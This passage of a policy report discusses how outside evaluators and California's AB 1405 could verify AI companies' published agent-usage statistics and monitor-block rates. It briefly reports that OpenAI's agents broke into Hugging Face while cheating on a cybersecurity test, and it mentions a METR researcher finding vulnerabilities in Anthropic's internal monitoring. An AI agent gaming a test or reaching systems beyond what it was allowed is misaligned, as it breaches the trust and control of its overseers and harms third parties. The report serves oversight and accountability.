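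AB 1405's most useful requirement for usage statistics is that auditors describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. An auditor who checked 300 records and found no errors, but couldn't find out whether the log was complete, would have to report that gap. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

The law also covers only audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. No California law requires developers to report an intervention rate, so the law probably would not cover a check of a rate that a company published voluntarily. If the state later required developers to report the rate, the register and independence rules would already exist.

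### Evaluators inside the companies

The quickest progress has come from voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover all of its deployments. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it stands to benefit if companies adopt the idea, but the argument applies well to usage statistics, because nobody can tell from a finished model how many agents a company left out of its count.

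On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had this access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

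METR can't access customer data, however, so it can't draw a random sample of customers' tool calls or check figures such as the 73%. It is much better placed to check figures on Anthropic's internal agents, including how much research Claude leads and how often the monitor blocks an action.

Some security specialists doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and that something will go unreviewed. This objection is strong if the reviewers must find every serious problem, but weaker if they are checking a single, well-defined statistic, because reading 300 randomly chosen records at five minutes each takes 25 hours.

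Independence is a harder problem because the companies choose their evaluators, and some evaluators do other business with them. Anthropic is paying for an evaluation by Accenture, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. California's AB 1405 might rule out an arrangement like Anthropic's with Accenture for a covered audit, since it bars auditors whose business relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

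OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

### Whether anyone has checked a usage statistic

As of December 2026, no outside body is confirmed to have recalculated a company's published figures on agent use from the underlying logs. METR came closest in May, when it reviewed the quality of Anthropic's staff survey, but it did not recount activity.

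Outsiders have done related work. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested whether the monitor works, which matters more than an accurate count of its alerts, but it didn't verify the count. METR and Redwood Research also documented how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR proposes that such investigations include reading transcripts and interviewing staff, which would also help check a statistic.

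The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of leading AI companies, could help develop standard methods for checking these statistics. It is unclear whether the institute has examined any usage figures.

METR's access at Anthropic should be enough for a first check. METR could randomly select 300 pieces of research that Anthropic's models rated as led by Claude and have people rate them again. If these raters decided that Claude had not led 60 of them, the published share of 26% would fall to about 21%, assuming the models hadn't missed other work that Claude led. Anthropic has already published the original percentage, so it would have little reason to redact the corrected one.
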